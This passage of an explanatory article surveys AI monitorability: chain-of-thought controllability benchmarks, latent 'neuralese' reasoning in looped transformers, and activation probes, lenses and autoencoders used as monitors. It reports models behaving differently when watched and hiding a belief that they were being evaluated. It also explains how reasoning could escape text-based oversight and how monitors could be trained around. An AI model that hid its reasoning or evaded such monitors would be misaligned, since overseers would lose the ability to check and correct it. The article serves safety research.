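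In the terms Korbak and colleagues used in 2025, a model that once wrote text out of necessity comes to write it out of propensity, and training could remove that propensity.

### How far models can control what they write

A second proxy is controllability, the share of attempts in which a model follows an instruction about its own chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, introduced a suite of more than 13,000 tasks to measure it. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain words. In one example from The Decoder, the model must answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning.

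The frontier models current at the time obeyed only 0.1% to 15.4% of the instructions, with GPT-5.2 Thinking at 0.2%. The full range in the accompanying paper went up to 36.1%. The models had usually understood the task, since they often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that would raise controllability, but the gains carried over poorly to new types of instruction.

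Scores fell when models reasoned for longer. Much of this drop would occur even if models made mistakes at a constant rate, because longer reasoning has more places to go wrong. If a model makes one mistake per 10,000 words on average, and the mistakes are independent, it has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 words without one, but only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000.

The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. In March, OpenAI reported that the controllability of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model fell more than tenfold while it trained on maths. In November, the lifecycle study concluded that reinforcement learning and data written by other models can both increase controllability. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards. A reward for correct maths answers does not encourage a model to follow instructions about its reasoning,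 so that ability can decay. A reward for following instructions in the visible output might strengthen it through the shared weights. Data written by another model could pass on the ability by imitation, if that model was following instructions about its reasoning when it wrote the data. Training runs that vary only the reward would test these guesses.

The low scores in March also depended on which models OpenAI tested. Cheng reported in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any model that was current at the time. Nobody had noticed because the model came out before the benchmark existed.

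In December, AISI reported that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still find this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the result applies only to explicit instructions and that AISI gives no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

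AISI defines monitorability more broadly than researchers who study only the chain of thought. Its *Technical primer* (2026) includes everything an overseer can learn from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence. In May, AISI predicted that the properties that oversight depends on would weaken unless someone intervened. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) have since tracked those properties in tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they conclude that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

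Low controllability makes it harder for a model to disguise its reasoning, whether it has been told to or has decided to. It offers little protection against training, because a gradient update changes which texts are probable whether or not the model could have changed them on request, as Google's small run illustrates. OpenAI likewise warns that direct optimisation pressure could reduce monitorability even while controllability stays low.

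### Reasoning that never becomes text

Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model carries out in its activations, with no written steps. Every language model does some of it, and the fixed stack of layers limits how much it can do before writing a token. A looped transformer relaxes this limit by running some layers several times. If $f$ is the repeated block of layers and $h_0$ its input, the model computes

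$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, r-1,$$

and passes $h_r$ on to the remaining layers. A 60-layer model that runs its middle 20 layers four times has the depth of a 120-layer model while storing the weights of 60. This is commercially attractive, because a smaller and cheaper model can do more.

A more radical design would feed the model's activations into the next pass instead of a written token. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most 17.6 bits of information, while the activations, a list of thousands of numbers, can carry far more. Researchers call this form of reasoning "neuralese" because people can't reliably read it.

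Greater depth reduces the amount of text that a task requires. If a calculation needs $S$ consecutive steps and one pass can perform $d$ of them, the model needs at least $\lceil S/d \rceil$ passes and so must write at least

$$\lceil S/d \rceil - 1$$

tokens before its answer. With 600 steps and a depth of 100, the minimum is five tokens. Doubling the depth lowers it to two, and a depth of 600 lowers it to zero. Real models write far more than the minimum, but only the minimum is guaranteed.

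Methods that act on the chain of thought have less to work with as the model writes down less of its reasoning. The gradient of an outcome reward has two terms, $\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)$ for the reasoning and $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z)$ for the answer. When the model does all its reasoning inside a fixed computation, it samples no $z$, and only $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ remains. An outcome reward can still improve the hidden reasoning, because the update passes back through every loop of that computation. But a process reward has no steps to score, and a developer can't mask the reasoning, train the model to imitate good examples of it, or reward it for being informative.

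In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with this technique, also known as recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the single worst development for AI safety so far. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence.

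If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is not a neuralese model, and it still has to write out its reasoning on long tasks. But AISI's results make the figure less reassuring. GPT-4 could do little in a single step, while Astra, with at most twice the depth, solves 40-minute competition problems without written working. Since depth can't be the main difference, Astra must be getting much more out of each layer. This fits the finding about perplexity and the earlier finding that ability without a chain of thought has grown faster than the architectural limit. A cap on depth would rule out neuralese but wouldn't stop that growth.

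Some critics object less to the size of the step than to the precedent. Hashim explains that they want a norm against companies trading monitorability for performance, and that a small exception weakens it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki himself has warned against a race into unmonitorability. Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure monitorability and report it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls for developers to report it to the EU's AI Office.

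### Reading the activations

If less of the reasoning reaches the text, overseers can try to read the activations. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one property. For an activation vector $h$, a typical probe computes

$$P(\text{property} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Probes are cheap enough to run all the time. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), they form the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it and, eventually, people. A probe finds only what its examples taught it to look for, however.

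Researchers can use a lens without first choosing a property to look for. Anthropic's Jacobian lens lists the concepts that an intermediate layer's activations represent. A Jacobian is a table of how small changes in one set of numbers would change another, and the lens averages many of them into one linear map per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into clusters, fits a map to each cluster and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably revealed intermediate results that the model was using in its reasoning. A tool like this might distinguish the two vowel counters while they were still writing identical text, if one represented vowels and the other represented positions in the word.

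Natural language autoencoders go further and describe activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, $V$, learns to turn an activation into a written description. The other, $A$, learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction error small, which one can write as

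$$\lVert h - A(V(h)) \rVert^2.$$

A vague description makes the activation hard to rebuild, so the training favours informative descriptions. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. An overseer would not have learned this from the chain of thought or the output. In another test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the model's training data.

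The descriptions are text that a model has learned to write for a reward, so they have the same problems as the chain of thought. Nothing in the objective requires them to be readable or true. As with the mutual-information reward, two models could in principle do well with a private code, or with a description that mixes accurate and invented details. The researchers found that the descriptions read plausibly and grew more informative over training, and they checked their main cases with other methods. A developer who trained a model until its activations produced innocent descriptions could no longer rely on the tool as a check, as with any other monitor.

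Lindsey explains that these tools have changed the plans of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team long aimed to account for a network's mechanisms completely, but it now concentrates on work that can help safety within six to 18 months, including monitors for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy such monitors now that models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and his co-authors, describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.
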